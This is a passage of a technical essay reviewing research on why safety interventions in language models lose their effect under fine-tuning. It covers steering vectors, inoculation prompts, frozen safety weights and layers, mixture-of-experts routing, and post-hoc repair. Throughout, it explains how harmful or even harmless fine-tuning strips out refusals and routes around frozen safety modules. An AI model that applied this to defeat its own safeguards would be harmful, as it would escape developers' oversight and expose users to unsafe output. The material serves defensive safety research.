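Fine-tuning with a random vector of the same length as the evil vector left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%. These results are evidence against the explanation that the model learns to give evil replies only when it detects an unusual signal, because any vector could then serve as the signal.

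Training also pushes against a random vector, so opposing pressure alone is not enough to prevent the trait. The data did not push the model along the random vector's direction, so there was no such push to reverse, and the model could offset the vector and still learn to be evil.

Much of the evil behavior that the vector failed to prevent depended on the wording of the system prompt used in training. The researchers trained all these models with the prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the models with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the evil score of the model trained with the evil vector fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while that of the model trained without a vector fell by only 6.7 points.

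Cancellation along a single direction also predicts too much protection at low strengths. Write L for the loss, ε for the vector's strength, v for the vector and hₜ for the activation at token t. Because the researchers add the same vector at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = sum over all tokens of (∂L/∂hₜ · v)

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along the vector changes sign. For the evil vector, the researchers measured the lowest loss at a strength of 0.75. The vehicle's equivalent is a boost of 2, which leaves the learner nothing to learn. But the model trained at a strength of 1, where the initial push already pointed away from evil, still reached a score of 63.3. It must have learned much of the trait in ways that this one direction doesn't capture.

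To test how much the direction matters, the researchers altered the training signal itself. During a single pass through the data, they took the part of the signal that lies along the evil direction, at every layer, and either forced it to point away from evil, forced it to point toward evil, or deleted it. These are the resulting evil scores:

| Fine-tuning on evil replies | Signal unaltered | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil | Deleted |
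|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| With the vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |

The direction of steering affects what the model learns. Steering the model away from evil almost completely prevented the trait, while steering it in a random direction left the score at 91.5. Steering toward evil made a model malicious even when the training replies were harmless, with a score of 97.7, but it also made the text much less coherent.

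Deleting the push along the evil direction had a smaller effect. With the vector on, the deletion raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, so most of the protection remained. Without the vector, it changed almost nothing, so the model can learn to be evil without that push. The researchers calculated that the evil direction accounts for at most about 8% of the vector's effect on the training signal, measured by squared size. Cancellation along the vector is therefore only part of how preventative steering works.

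Some of the remaining effect carries over from one trait to another. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on sycophantic replies, an evil vector at strength 5 lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. A sycophancy vector of the same strength lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4. The push along each direction before training predicted this asymmetry. A model that offsets one vector may therefore also show unintended changes in related behaviours.

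### Asking for the trait in the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* takes the same approach but uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction to be evil to each training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. When Grant and colleagues picked one of three such instructions at random for each example, the model's later evil score was 31.6, about the same as with the vector. The score was 1.7 with a single fixed instruction and 75.7 with ten different ones.

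The two methods reach similar scores in different ways. A malicious reply is less surprising after an instruction to be malicious, so the instruction lowered the average error per token on the training data from 3.70 to 3.36 and left less for the weights to learn. The vector at strength 2 raised the error to 3.97, because it pushed the model further than fitting the data required.

The prompts accordingly brought the push along the evil direction close to zero (0.0023) without reversing it. After training, the model's own activations had moved 2.2 *toward* evil, compared with 5.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the push didn't weaken the method, since the evil score after one pass was 1.2 with the push and 1.1 without it.

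A model with nothing left to correct does not change, so inoculation prompting should do little to reduce a trait that the model already has. For the strongly evil model, three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points more than ordinary training did, compared with 61.0 for the vector. A single fixed prompt lowered a moderately evil model's score from 34.3 to about 26 on average, while the vector lowered it to 2.1.

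Comparing the two methods across models shows that the size of the reversal doesn't predict how well a model is protected. The researchers set each method's strength so that both would interfere about equally with learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals, although the match was only approximate:

| Model | Push: no defence | Push: vector | Push: prompts | Evil score: no defence | Evil score: vector | Evil score: prompts |
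|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 0.0069 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 0.0022 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | −0.0063 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

The vector reversed the push most strongly in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model still ended with a score of 55.8. The prompts changed the push far less and lowered the score to 0.9. Results also varied between traits. On Qwen2.5-7B, vectors for talking like a pirate, answering in Spanish and writing in capitals completely prevented those habits. A vector for making things up produced a large reversal but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

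### When the vector stands for a good trait

These experiments mostly use vectors for unwanted traits. A safety module would add a vector for a safe trait, such as refusing harmful requests, and the worry is that training would shift the model against it. This is an inference from the results for unwanted traits. The arithmetic is the same for good and bad traits, but Grant and colleagues did not set out to test whether a model learns to cancel a safety vector.

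Their closest case is a set of runs on optimism. Qwen2.5-7B was already optimistic, scoring 77.7, and fine-tuning on optimistic replies raised the score to 88.7. When the researchers switched on an optimism vector during the same fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, the score was 67.5, lower than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was meant to teach optimism.

If refusal behaves like optimism, a developer could fine-tune a model on exemplary refusals with a refusal vector switched on, and the model could then refuse less without the vector than it did before training. The problem would be hard to notice while the vector stayed on, because the vector would make up for the model's weaker tendency to refuse. A safety instruction in the training prompts could have a similar but milder effect, because the model would have less to learn about behaving safely without the instruction.

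A vector that opposes the training data is a harder test, and Grant and colleagues came close to running it by accident in one of their failed attempts. To extract a vector, they told Qwen3-4B to be evil, but it refused almost every time, so the vector separated refusals from normal answers. Keeping this vector on while fine-tuning on evil replies did not protect the model. The vector also made the model incoherent before fine-tuning, so it was hardly a working safety module, and they replaced it with one computed from another model's text.

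### A refusal vector that lost its effect

Bhalla and colleagues studied refusal directly. They applied direct preference optimisation to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In Dolci, their main dataset, some of the preferred replies comply with harmful requests. Ordinary training on such data made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

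The researchers wanted to strengthen the models' refusal of harmful requests without making them refuse harmless ones. They first applied a refusal vector while the models trained on the preferred replies, but the results were disappointing.

The S-shaped curves of refusal against vector strength show that the vector had less effect on models that had trained with steering on, which may explain this result. The vector may have lost effect because training moved the direction that represents refusal, so the old vector no longer pointed along it. The researchers therefore computed a new vector from each trained model. The loss was smaller with the new vectors, but it did not disappear.

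The refusal direction seems to have moved, and the models also seem to have responded less to a vector that pointed the right way. This weaker response looks like desensitisation, since pure cancellation would shift the S-shaped curve sideways without flattening it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may find a way around the steering when the data teach the opposite of what the steering is meant to strengthen. The curves fit this explanation, but they don't show which internal changes weakened the vector's effect.

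This partly supports the mirror image of Grant and colleagues' result, because a vector for a safe behaviour lost some of its effect after training with it switched on. But the loss differed in form from the shift in activations they measured, and it occurred under a different kind of training.

To fix this, Bhalla and colleagues added the refusal vector while the model processed the rejected replies instead of the preferred ones. Some rejected replies are refusals of harmful requests, so training the model to disfavor them makes it refuse less. They intended the vector to account for these refusals, so that training would do less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. This worked better than steering on the preferred replies, and the refusal vector kept more of its effect after training.

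Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in these refusal experiments, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. In their earlier tests with planted traits such as overconfidence, it had made most of the traits much rarer, as had steering and reward shaping.

### Putting refusal into the reward

Reward shaping gave the best results. It leaves the activations unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that depends on how strongly a reply expresses refusal. It was the only method tested that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. Giving the term more weight increased refusals further, so developers could choose how much general ability to give up for safety.

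They also tried data filtering, which removes the examples that teach the wrong behaviour. Filtering can stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests, but unlike reward shaping, it can't make refusal stronger than the remaining data do.

If the argument for cancellation is right, reward shaping should also do better than steering, because when refusal is part of the objective, a learner that drifts away from refusing lowers its score. Bhalla and colleagues make the related point that steering at a particular layer forces the behaviour through one internal route, whereas changing the objective lets training find a route.

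Reward shaping also has limits. When the researchers used it against sycophancy, which had few clear examples in their preference data, even a large weight only returned the model to about its level of sycophancy before preference training. Raising the weight further lowered accuracy on general tests without changing sycophancy. Reward shaping worked better for making a model playful, but the model's general ability declined steadily as the weight increased.

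### Leaving the vector out of the update

Training can also make a model absorb a vector instead of offsetting it. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switches the vector on while the model writes its replies and off when calculating the weight updates. The method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

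Each group contains replies sampled at several strengths of the vector, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each reply's reward is its score for correctness plus a bonus proportional to the strength. The update then makes the model *without* the vector more likely to write the better-rewarded replies.

The vehicle example shows why this has the opposite result. Suppose the learner commands 5 on average, and the software subtracts 1 from half of the commands and adds 1 to the others. Slower runs earn a bonus of 1, faster runs lose 1, and the rewards are otherwise equal. If the software treats the executed speeds as the learner's commands, speeds below 5 get above-average rewards, so the average command falls. If it records the original commands, the bonus is unrelated to those commands, and the learner gains nothing from it on average.

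This works only if the offset varies between runs and the safer runs earn higher reward. If the offset is constant, the learner has nothing to compare. When both conditions hold, the learner moves toward what the module would have produced until the two agree, and the engineers can then remove the module.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on maths and general-knowledge questions, with vectors for expertise, confidence, answer length and resistance to misleading context. They report better control of these behaviours than with reward shaping, with equal or better accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues preferred reward shaping, but their steering was on during the update itself, so the two findings don't conflict. Zhang and colleagues didn't test refusal, so it is still unclear whether a model would absorb a safety vector equally well.

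### Offsetting without training

A network can also offset an intervention without being trained to do so. When researchers switch off one part of a language model, later layers sometimes make up for some of the loss within the same run, an effect called *self-repair*. Later layers could in principle dampen a steering vector in the same way. Any such effect would be present before fine-tuning, so engineers need to compare the response curves from before and after training to see what training changed.

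A steering vector can have a large effect during fine-tuning even if it has little effect beforehand. When Grant and colleagues added a pirate vector at strength 3 to Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.1 for pirate speech. Fine-tuning on pirate replies without the vector raised the score to 95.2. When they kept the vector on during fine-tuning and switched it off afterwards, the score was 2.5.

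## Freezing safety-related weights while the rest is fine-tuned

Instead of adding a new signal with a steering vector, developers can try to protect the safe behaviour a language model already has. They look for the weights on which its refusals depend, freeze those, and fine-tune the rest. The frozen weights are then the safety module, and the rest are the learner. This module is like a stage in the middle of the vehicle's controls that always subtracts 2. Trainable stages before and after it can add the 2 back, so unlike a filter, it doesn't determine the final output.

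### Finding the weights to freeze

Researchers usually look for these weights by disturbing parts of a model and watching its refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave Llama 2 Chat models a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. For every weight W, they estimated how much the prediction error L on the refusals would change if W were zero:

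importance of W = |W × ∂L/∂W|, averaged over the examples

The model needs many of the high-scoring weights to write anything at all. Deleting the highest-scoring ones made the 7-billion-parameter model unsafe, but it also lowered average accuracy on general tests from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore computed the same score on ordinary instructions and excluded every weight that also ranked highly there, which left less than 3% of the model's weights. After only these remaining weights were deleted, the model almost never refused harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed above 50%.

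Other groups look for whole layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, strengthened and weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 8B, and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a few neighbouring layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also points to the middle of the network.

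A third approach is to find a *subspace*, a set of directions in which many weights change together. Researchers can find this subspace by subtracting a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and keeping the largest components of the difference.

Deleting part of a model can show that refusal needs that part, but not that refusal needs nothing else. Even if that part is frozen, fine-tuning can still change other weights that refusal may depend on.

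### The 2024 freezing experiment

Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring safety weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, they measured how many harmful requests the model failed to refuse:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
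| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

One study concluded that freezing worked only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples and more than half of its weights were frozen. The study suggested that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

The figures are compatible with that idea but don't test it. If the training data reward unsafe replies, the unfrozen weights can simply learn to produce them. If the data are harmless, training can still disturb unfrozen weights that refusal also needs, which would be forgetting. Rerouting requires the frozen part to keep working as before while the rest of the model learns to produce unsafe replies despite it. Data that reward unsafe replies create an incentive for this.

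Forgetting seems the simplest explanation for Wei and colleagues' result. Alpaca is not a collection of harmful replies, so training on it did little to reinforce the behaviour that the frozen weights were meant to prevent. A third of the model's weights could still change, and refusal may well have depended on some of them.

### Where freezing preserved safety

Other experiments had better results. Li, Yao and colleagues froze their safety layers while fine-tuning the rest on ordinary data or data with a planted trigger but no malicious content. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze individual weights, as Wei and colleagues had, and also preserved much of the model's safety.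 Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and varied how many of the 100 training examples were harmful.

| Experiment | Training data | Frozen | Refusals without freezing | Refusals with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 ordinary instructions | 67% of weights | 47% | 77% |
| Same | 100 ordinary instructions | 67% of weights | 6% | 11% |
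| Kim, Won and colleagues, safety-tuned Llama 2 7B | A downstream task | 50% of weights | 46% | 82% |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 100 examples, 5 harmful | 18 layers | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| Same | 100 examples, 15 harmful | 18 layers | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| Same | 100 harmful examples | 18 layers | 0% | 0–1% |

All three groups detect refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I cannot". Kim, Won and colleagues average over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt, so their test is harder than Wei and colleagues', which uses only plain requests. This makes the difference between their results more puzzling, since both groups used versions of Llama 2 7B and froze large shares of the weights. The training data may explain part of the difference, because Wei and colleagues used Alpaca, which trains a model to follow all sorts of instructions, whereas Kim, Won and colleagues mostly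 used narrower tasks such as maths or medical questions. But the groups also used different training settings and versions of the model, so the comparison can't show whether the data was responsible.

Lee and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because only the data differ between the rows of their table. As a control, they also froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. With five harmful examples among the hundred, this preserved only 2–6% of refusals, so it mattered which layers were frozen, not just how many. The model with its first 18 layers frozen still learned the task. This kind of freeze could therefore help a company whose customers accidentally upload a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't help against a customer who can choose how many to upload.

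They also retested the published safety layers on four models, freezing those layers while fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, down from over 92% before fine-tuning, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere worked about as well. This doesn't contradict Li, Yao and colleagues, whose data contained no malicious examples. Their layers may be the right ones to freeze to prevent forgetting, but still offer little protection when training rewards unsafe replies.

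The refusal counts somewhat understate the effect of freezing because they include only replies that contain set phrases. When asked for a data-stealing program, one frozen Llama model restated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". This reply contains none of the set phrases, but it gives the user nothing harmful. Across six models trained on 100 harmful examples, freezing raised the share of such replies from 7% to 30%. A separate safety classifier rated 89–95% of OLMo 2 13B's replies unsafe without the freeze and 23–63% with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe share fell only slightly, from 94–98% to 89–92%.

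### Whether safety has a place of its own

Freezing would be most useful if safety occupied a part of the model that other learning didn't need. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They obtained candidate safety directions by comparing each model's weights before and after alignment or safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay along those directions.

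The weight changes from the maths training and the harmful training overlapped with these directions to the same degree. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training. In both cases, keeping the part of the change along these directions preserved more of what the model had learned than keeping an equally large part along random ones. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

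In another test, 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the weight change along the candidate directions, the model became less harmful but also worse at maths. Its maths ability declined faster than when they removed random directions, with no extra gain in safety.

Wei and colleagues showed that deleting a few weights can destroy refusal while leaving most other abilities intact. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the changes fine-tuning makes don't divide neatly into safe and unsafe directions. The two results are compatible, but the second is more relevant here because freezing weights restricts the changes fine-tuning can make. It covers only linear subspaces, however, so a more complicated separation could still exist.

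Kim, Won and colleagues think freezing can work better with a different choice of coordinates. They recorded the activations entering each layer while the model processed harmful requests and refusals, and found the directions in which these activations were largest. They rewrote each weight matrix in terms of those directions and froze the entries that most affected the prediction of refusals. With 10% of entries frozen, jailbreaks and plain harmful requests succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 34% when they froze 10% of the original weights.

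A second comparison, on Llama 2 7B Chat trained on maths problems, showed a smaller benefit:

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No freezing | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important weights frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing well-chosen ordinary weights. Some of that improvement may be due to the learning rates, which the researchers chose separately for each method. Two earlier methods that select safety neurons did much worse in the same study. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about 55% of harmful requests succeeded with them, compared with 9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

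### Forgetting under harmless training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can quickly weaken a model's safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 75%. For a version with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, the share rose from 0% to 60%.

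One explanation is that a few examples in harmless datasets push the model toward harmful behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their training gradients resembled those of harmful data. After training on the 100 least similar examples, the model still gave unsafe answers to 53% of requests, compared with 76% after training on a random 100. With a second ranking method, the figures were 67% and 76%. Examples that push toward harmful behaviour evidently make the damage to safety worse, but much of the damage occurs without them.

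Fine-tuning on harmless examples can still change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Li, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by whether the model's activations looked more like those for harmful answers or those for refusals. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples nearest to harmful answers raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.5% to 39%, while 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%. The 1,000 examples nearest to refusals lowered it to 0%. Some ordinary examples apparently reward general compliance, so rewarding unsafe output and merely forgetting safety aren't sharply distinct. The best way to estimate how much each effect contributes is to vary the data while keeping the model and training settings the same.

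Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety declined far more than other abilities. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also fell from 69% to 55%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. The training thus did considerable general damage, as one would expect from forgetting.

Safety also depends on how far the weights move during fine-tuning. With LoRA, which limits that movement, fine-tuning on 100 examples left the unsafe share at 2%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 45%. Freezing part of a model also limits movement, so a freeze that works for a short training run may only delay the loss of safety, especially if freezing other weights would work equally well.

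### How curvature can bend a harmless update

Training unrelated to safety can still damage it. A model has billions of weights, and if only a few directions matter for safety, an unrelated update should mostly miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training can miss these directions at first and move into them later.

For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

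½ × ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's replies to safety-related prompts. Their result needs three conditions:

- *Low-rank sensitivity*: F is large in only a few directions, so most small changes barely affect safety.
- *Initial orthogonality*: at the start, training pushes almost entirely along other directions.
- *Curvature coupling*: as the weights move, the slope of the training loss turns toward the sensitive directions.

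For example, suppose a model has two weights, x, which is useful for the task, and y, which matters for safety. Both start at 0, and the training loss is −x − xy. At the start, the slope of the loss is −1 in x and 0 in y, so training changes only x. But the slope in y is −x, so once x has grown, training raises y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If safety falls by ½y², the drop is about t⁴/8, so training twice as long makes it 16 times as large.

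Springer and colleagues prove a general version. Write γ for the strength of the coupling and ε for the small push toward the sensitive directions at the start. Weighted by its effect on safety, the movement into those directions is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt − terms of order t³

Early in training, the safety loss then grows with the fourth or a higher power of time. A developer who checks safety after a few steps could see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the rest of the run would be harmless.

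Freezing y would solve the problem in the two-weight model. The researchers argue that in a real network, the sensitive directions turn as other weights change. A freeze chosen before training would then gradually end up protecting the wrong directions, even though nothing had pushed against safety or bypassed the frozen weights.

The experiments support only part of this theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that F is concentrated in a few directions. They also measured how much the finished weight change overlapped with those directions in two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that harmed safety more, with one clear exception. With LoRA, the pattern wasn't clear. They did not measure the coupling itself, because it takes too much computation. Since the overlap score uses the weights after training, it can't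 show whether the updates pointed toward the sensitive directions from the first step or turned toward them during training.

### Training around frozen layers

To show rerouting, researchers have to find out what the frozen part still does. Lee and colleagues used *activation patching*, in which they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. If the fine-tuned model then refuses, the later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input.

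Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing after it was trained on 100 harmful examples with no layers frozen. Patching at layer 12 had almost no effect, but patching at layer 15 brought refusals back to 77–91%. When the training was repeated with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model again stopped refusing, and patching didn't restore most refusals until layer 27 or 28.

Training can't damage frozen layers, so some shift was inevitable. Comparing the layers above the freeze is more telling, because training changed them in both runs. In the model with nothing frozen, these layers still produced refusals when given the original activations. In the model with frozen layers, they received the original activations from layer 17 on every prompt but did not produce refusals. Freezing the lower layers had therefore changed what the upper layers learned.

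This is good evidence that training can compensate for a frozen safety module inside a language model. "Rerouting" is a slightly misleading name for it, since every signal still passes through the frozen layers. The later layers have stopped turning that signal into a refusal, which is closer to desensitisation than to bypass. If developers freeze only scattered weights or a middle band, the learner can also change what reaches the frozen part or use unfrozen weights beside it.

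The evidence is strongest for this one model. In the five others that Lee and colleagues tested, patching worked only two to nine layers above the frozen part, and in some that point had hardly moved from its position without a freeze. All the training data in these tests were harmful, so training directly pushed the model to compensate. No comparable evidence shows that models reroute when the data are harmless, the case for which Wei and colleagues suggested new pathways.

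Freezing more layers helped some models. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo 2 13B still refused 90–96% of harmful requests and OLMo 2 7B refused 66–73%, but the other four models refused at most 11%.

### Weaker signs of an intact mechanism

Guo and colleagues also argue that safety survives inside the fine-tuned model and only its connection to the output breaks. They decoded the activations at each layer as if it were the last. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words.

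The patching result is weak evidence of where the damage is. Only the final conversion into word scores comes after the last layer, so copying that layer's activation would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was. The surviving refusal scores are more informative, but they don't show that the original safety mechanism is intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning shifts and distorts the internal directions that represent refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to restore Guo and colleagues' models, which is consistent with a mostly intact mechanism. But a capable model might also learn to refuse from ten examples even if much of the mechanism were gone.

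Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's activations. It still ranked prompts well after harmful fine-tuning, but in a control, classifiers trained on models that had never had safety training did almost as well. The classifier's performance therefore does not establish that the safety mechanism survived, because a model can recognise a harmful request without having any tendency to refuse it.

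A more convincing test is to block the suspected new route and see whether the old behaviour returns. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes such a test on two reasoning models. Removing neurons specific to reasoning made the models clearly safer, while removing 20% of neurons at random didn't. This suggests that reasoning training had masked a safety mechanism rather than erased it. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that reasons less well may also be worse at producing harmful answers.

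### When requests go to different experts

In *mixture-of-experts* models, many layers contain several alternative networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In models with safety training, harmful requests consistently activate certain experts. Disabling those experts makes the model much less safe, even though all its weights stay the same. Freezing those experts would therefore not be enough, because fine-tuning could teach the router to send harmful requests to other experts, which would be bypass in the strict sense.

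*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. Its measure, *safety routing drift*, is the KL divergence between the router's probabilities for a harmful request before and after fine-tuning, and it is zero if they don't change. Suppose a router gives one expert a probability of 80% and another 20%. If fine-tuning reverses these figures, the drift is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83.

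In three models, drift grew during training on 5,500 Alpaca examples, and grew more when 500 of the training examples were harmful. Unsafe replies increased as drift grew. This is weak evidence that drift caused them, since almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with the loss of safety.

The researchers' defence, SafeMoE, provides better evidence. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, it trains the model to route 100 harmful instructions as the original model did. It doesn't train the model to refuse them. These are the shares of unsafe replies after fine-tuning:

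| Model | Harmful training examples | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 500, with 5,000 dialogue summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 500, with 5,000 dialogue summaries | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 500 only | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 500 only | 7% | 79% | 3% |

Keeping the original routing preserved most of the safety, even when every training example was harmful. Other parts of the model may matter too, because the router chooses experts based on the activations it receives. Keeping its choices the same in every layer therefore also limits how much the rest of the model can change its response to harmful requests. Unlike a freeze, SafeMoE adds a term to the training objective that keeps the learner close to the original routing.

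In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety fine-tuning can make a model appear safer by changing which experts it uses, without repairing the experts that successful jailbreaks activate. Their method first holds the routing fixed and trains only those experts, so the model can't appear safer by avoiding them. It then trains the router to treat jailbreak prompts more like prompts the model already handles safely.

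## Adding the safety module after training

Steering vectors and frozen weights can lose their effect because the learner trains with them in place. The obvious remedy is to train the learner alone and add the module afterwards. In the vehicle example, a learner that trains without the offset settles on a command of 5. When the engineers then attach the module, the car drives at 3. Training did not favour a command of 7, because without the module that command gave a speed of 7 and a reward of −4.

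The car relies on the module for safety, since its learner still proposes a speed of 5. Its speed stays at 3 only until someone trains the learner with the module attached. The speed then rises back toward 5, reaching 4.79 after ten steps of gradient descent.

### Suppressed images that came back

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, compared the two orders of training in an image generator. They took Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model that makes pictures from text prompts, and trained a LoRA adapter to suppress nudity. They then trained another adapter to draw in an anime style, using three sets of pictures that they had checked for exposed body parts. The finished model always had the weights

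original weights + safety adapter + style adapter

and the only difference was whether they left the safety adapter attached while the style adapter trained. ESD and SDD are two methods of training the safety adapter. The table gives the share of generated images with exposed body parts, for prompts that ask for nudity or hint at it:

| Style training data | No safety training | ESD, attached | ESD, detached | SDD, attached | SDD, detached |
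|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 56.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Pokémon | 47.0% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 21.3% | 1.5% |
| Naruto | 53.0% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| Danbooru | 52.5% | 25.3% | 8.5% | 38.5% | 2.3% |

Training the style adapter beside the safety adapter caused the increase in nudity. The anime pictures didn't cause it, because the same pictures slightly reduced nudity in the model without safety training.

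Another experiment suggests that training cancels the safety adapter. The researchers used five photographs to teach the model to draw a pair of sneakers, then tested it without the safety adapter. 62% of its images were harmful if the sneaker adapter had been trained alongside the safety adapter, compared with 32% if it had been trained alone. The offset vehicle shows the same pattern without its module. It drives at 7 if the learner has cancelled the module and at 5 if the learner trained without it.

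It is less clear why training on harmless pictures would push against a safety adapter. Unsafe images increased early in training, before the model had picked up the anime style, and Kim, Choi and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back toward their original state. The adapter probably also makes ordinary pictures slightly worse. Adding it raised the model's score on a standard measure of distance from real images from 16.5 to 18.0. Undoing the adapter would then be a quick way to reduce the error on almost any pictures. Grant and colleagues saw something similar when training pushed back against a random vector.

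The nudity detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 38.5% and 2.3% is far too large to come from such mistakes. Further training doesn't always undo a safety edit. When the researchers applied the safety training to the model's full weights and then added a Pokémon adapter, the share of unsafe images barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%.

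Separate training also doesn't strengthen a weak module. In a test on other harmful content, a classifier judged 41.4% of images inappropriate even before the style training. The average rose to 66.6% when the safety adapter was attached during that training and to 48.7% when it was detached. A new task can also change the learner's output in ways unrelated to the module. If a new job teaches the vehicle's learner to command 8, the offset brings the car down only to 6, even though the learner was never trained with the module.

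### Repairing a fine-tuned language model

Developers often can't detach the safety training of a language model, because it runs through the same weights that a customer has already fine-tuned. Several methods therefore repair the model afterwards. RESTA makes an unsafe copy of the original model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds the difference to the fine-tuned model:

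repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + λ × (original weights − unsafe weights)

where λ sets the strength. SafeLoRA and SafeDelta instead work on the fine-tuning update, removing or shrinking the parts that seem to threaten safety.

Kim, Won and colleagues tried RESTA and SafeDelta on six chat models fine-tuned on maths problems. Each cell gives the success rate of harmful requests, then the maths accuracy:

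| Model | No repair | RESTA | SafeDelta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8%, 41.2% | 10.6%, 36.9% | 5.6%, 19.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.0%, 45.9% | 10.3%, 44.2% | 1.0%, 28.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.7%, 21.5% | 8.1%, 20.6% | 6.5%, 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3%, 12.1% | 6.7%, 10.6% | 4.6%, 1.2% |
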